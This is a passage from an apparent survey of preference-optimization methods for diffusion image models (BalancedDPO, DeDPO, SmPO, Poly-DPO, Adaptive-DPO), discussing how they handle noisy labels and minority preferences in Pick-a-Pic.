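*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the human label with a majority vote of scoring models such as HPS, CLIP, PickScore and an aesthetics predictor. Voting prevents small differences in aesthetics from dominating, as they would if the scores were added up, because in the paper's examples aesthetics scores are around 4.4 and HPS scores around 0.28. But a vote ignores how much better one picture is than the other, and unlike Semi-DPO's filter, it assigns a winner even when the models are divided.

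With Stable Diffusion 2.1, BalancedDPO beat Diffusion-DPO in 54% of comparisons according to HPS and in 66–70% according to CLIP, PickScore and aesthetics. These scorers also supplied the training labels, so the objection about shared scorers fully applies. The two methods also differ in more than their labels, because BalancedDPO updates its reference model during training, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

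Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined each user's label in Pick-a-Pic with the choices of four scoring models and trained SD1.5 on the majority vote. This raised the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32. Their own method, Adaptive-DPO, reached 0.43 without using scoring models to choose labels.

Pham and colleagues treat human labels as the standard and use a small number of them to correct machine labels. Their method, DeDPO, gives every pair of pictures a machine label of 1 or 0, depending on which picture the machine ranks higher. Where a pair also has a human label, DeDPO adds a correction, which is the human label minus the machine label, multiplied by the total number of pairs and divided by the number that people labelled.

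Suppose that in 100 similar pairs, people would prefer the first picture 80 times, but the machine always chooses the second. People label a random 25 of the pairs and choose the first picture in 20. Each of those 20 gets a target of 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4, and the other 80 pairs get 0. The average target is 80/100, which matches the human preference rate even though the machine was usually wrong. With a quarter of the human labels, DeDPO came close to the results of training on all of them. The correction relies on people labelling a random sample. It also treats their labels as right, whereas Semi-DPO discards any label that differs from the prediction of any of its five models.

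### Changing the loss, or collecting cleaner pairs

*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) uses PickScore to replace each binary label with a probability. A pair has less influence the closer its two pictures are in quality, much as a divided vote shrinks the margin in the soft-label method for text. The method (SmPO) also creates the half-finished pictures used in training by working backwards from the finished picture to estimate the path the model would have taken, rather than by adding the usual random static. Smoothing is gentler than filtering because a doubtful pair keeps some weight. But if PickScore scores glossy pictures too highly, for instance, the probabilities will have the same bias.

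Poly-DPO, by Li, Wu and colleagues, uses no outside model. It adds one term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(m) + α σ(−m)

The extra term is the sigmoid loss, which ROPO also mixes with DPO's loss for text. With α = 4, a pair at a margin of −4 gets 0.7 times the gradient weight it had at the start of training, compared with almost twice the weight under DPO's loss alone. Li, Wu and colleagues recommend a positive α for datasets with many conflicts and a negative one for datasets that are too easy.

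On Pick-a-Pic, this small change raised the GenEval score over Diffusion-DPO's by 6.9 points on SD1.5 and 2.3 on SDXL. Both gains are larger than Semi-DPO's, although Poly-DPO needs neither a committee nor repeated training. Training and testing may have differed between the two papers, so the comparison with Semi-DPO is not direct. Still, a change to the loss seems worth trying before building a more complicated system.

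Li, Wu and colleagues also built a dataset called ViPO, with a million pairs of pictures and 300,000 pairs of videos. They used newer generators and divided the pictures equally into five groups, for beauty, faithfulness to the prompt, legible text, realistic people and composition. Several vision-language models filtered and labelled the pairs. On this dataset, the best value of α was close to zero, which makes Poly-DPO almost the same as ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

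The researchers conclude that good data make a special loss unnecessary. Separating the qualities should remove many of the conflicts found in Pick-a-Pic. But while an α near zero shows that the labels are consistent enough to learn from, it doesn't show that people would agree with them. If the labelling models all score saturated colours higher, their labels will be consistent but still wrong for many users.

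### What happens to unusual tastes

Disagreement between people is probably even harder to distinguish from labelling error with pictures than with text, because there are fewer facts to check. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed 25 people a Pick-a-Pic pair for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the picture that the original user had rejected, but seven agreed with the user, so the label seems unlikely to be an accidental error.

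Adaptive-DPO would nevertheless tend to give such a label less weight. It compares the current policy with a running average of its earlier versions and scores each pair by multiplying two indicators of a wrong label: how much the two models contradict the label and how much their margins vary. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the share of flipped pairs rose with this score. With 30% flipped, Adaptive-DPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO without any flips. But it also gained 0.27 on the unmodified labels, so part of its advantage may have little to do with finding errors.

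The paper's method detects minority preferences in order to suppress them, so the word "minority-aware" in the subtitle could mislead readers. *α-DPO* also treats individual tastes as noisy data, alongside mislabelled pairs, and changes the training objective to make it less sensitive to both.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each person instead. This is possible because Pick-a-Pic records which anonymous user made each choice. The paper takes the 631 users with the most pairs, sets aside 50 pairs from each for testing, and learns each user's preferences from the rest. A consistent taste for muted colours is then not treated as a mistake just because most users like bright ones. However, the 631 users are only about one in seven of those in the training data. The others made fewer choices, which makes it harder to distinguish a lasting taste from a few wrong clicks.
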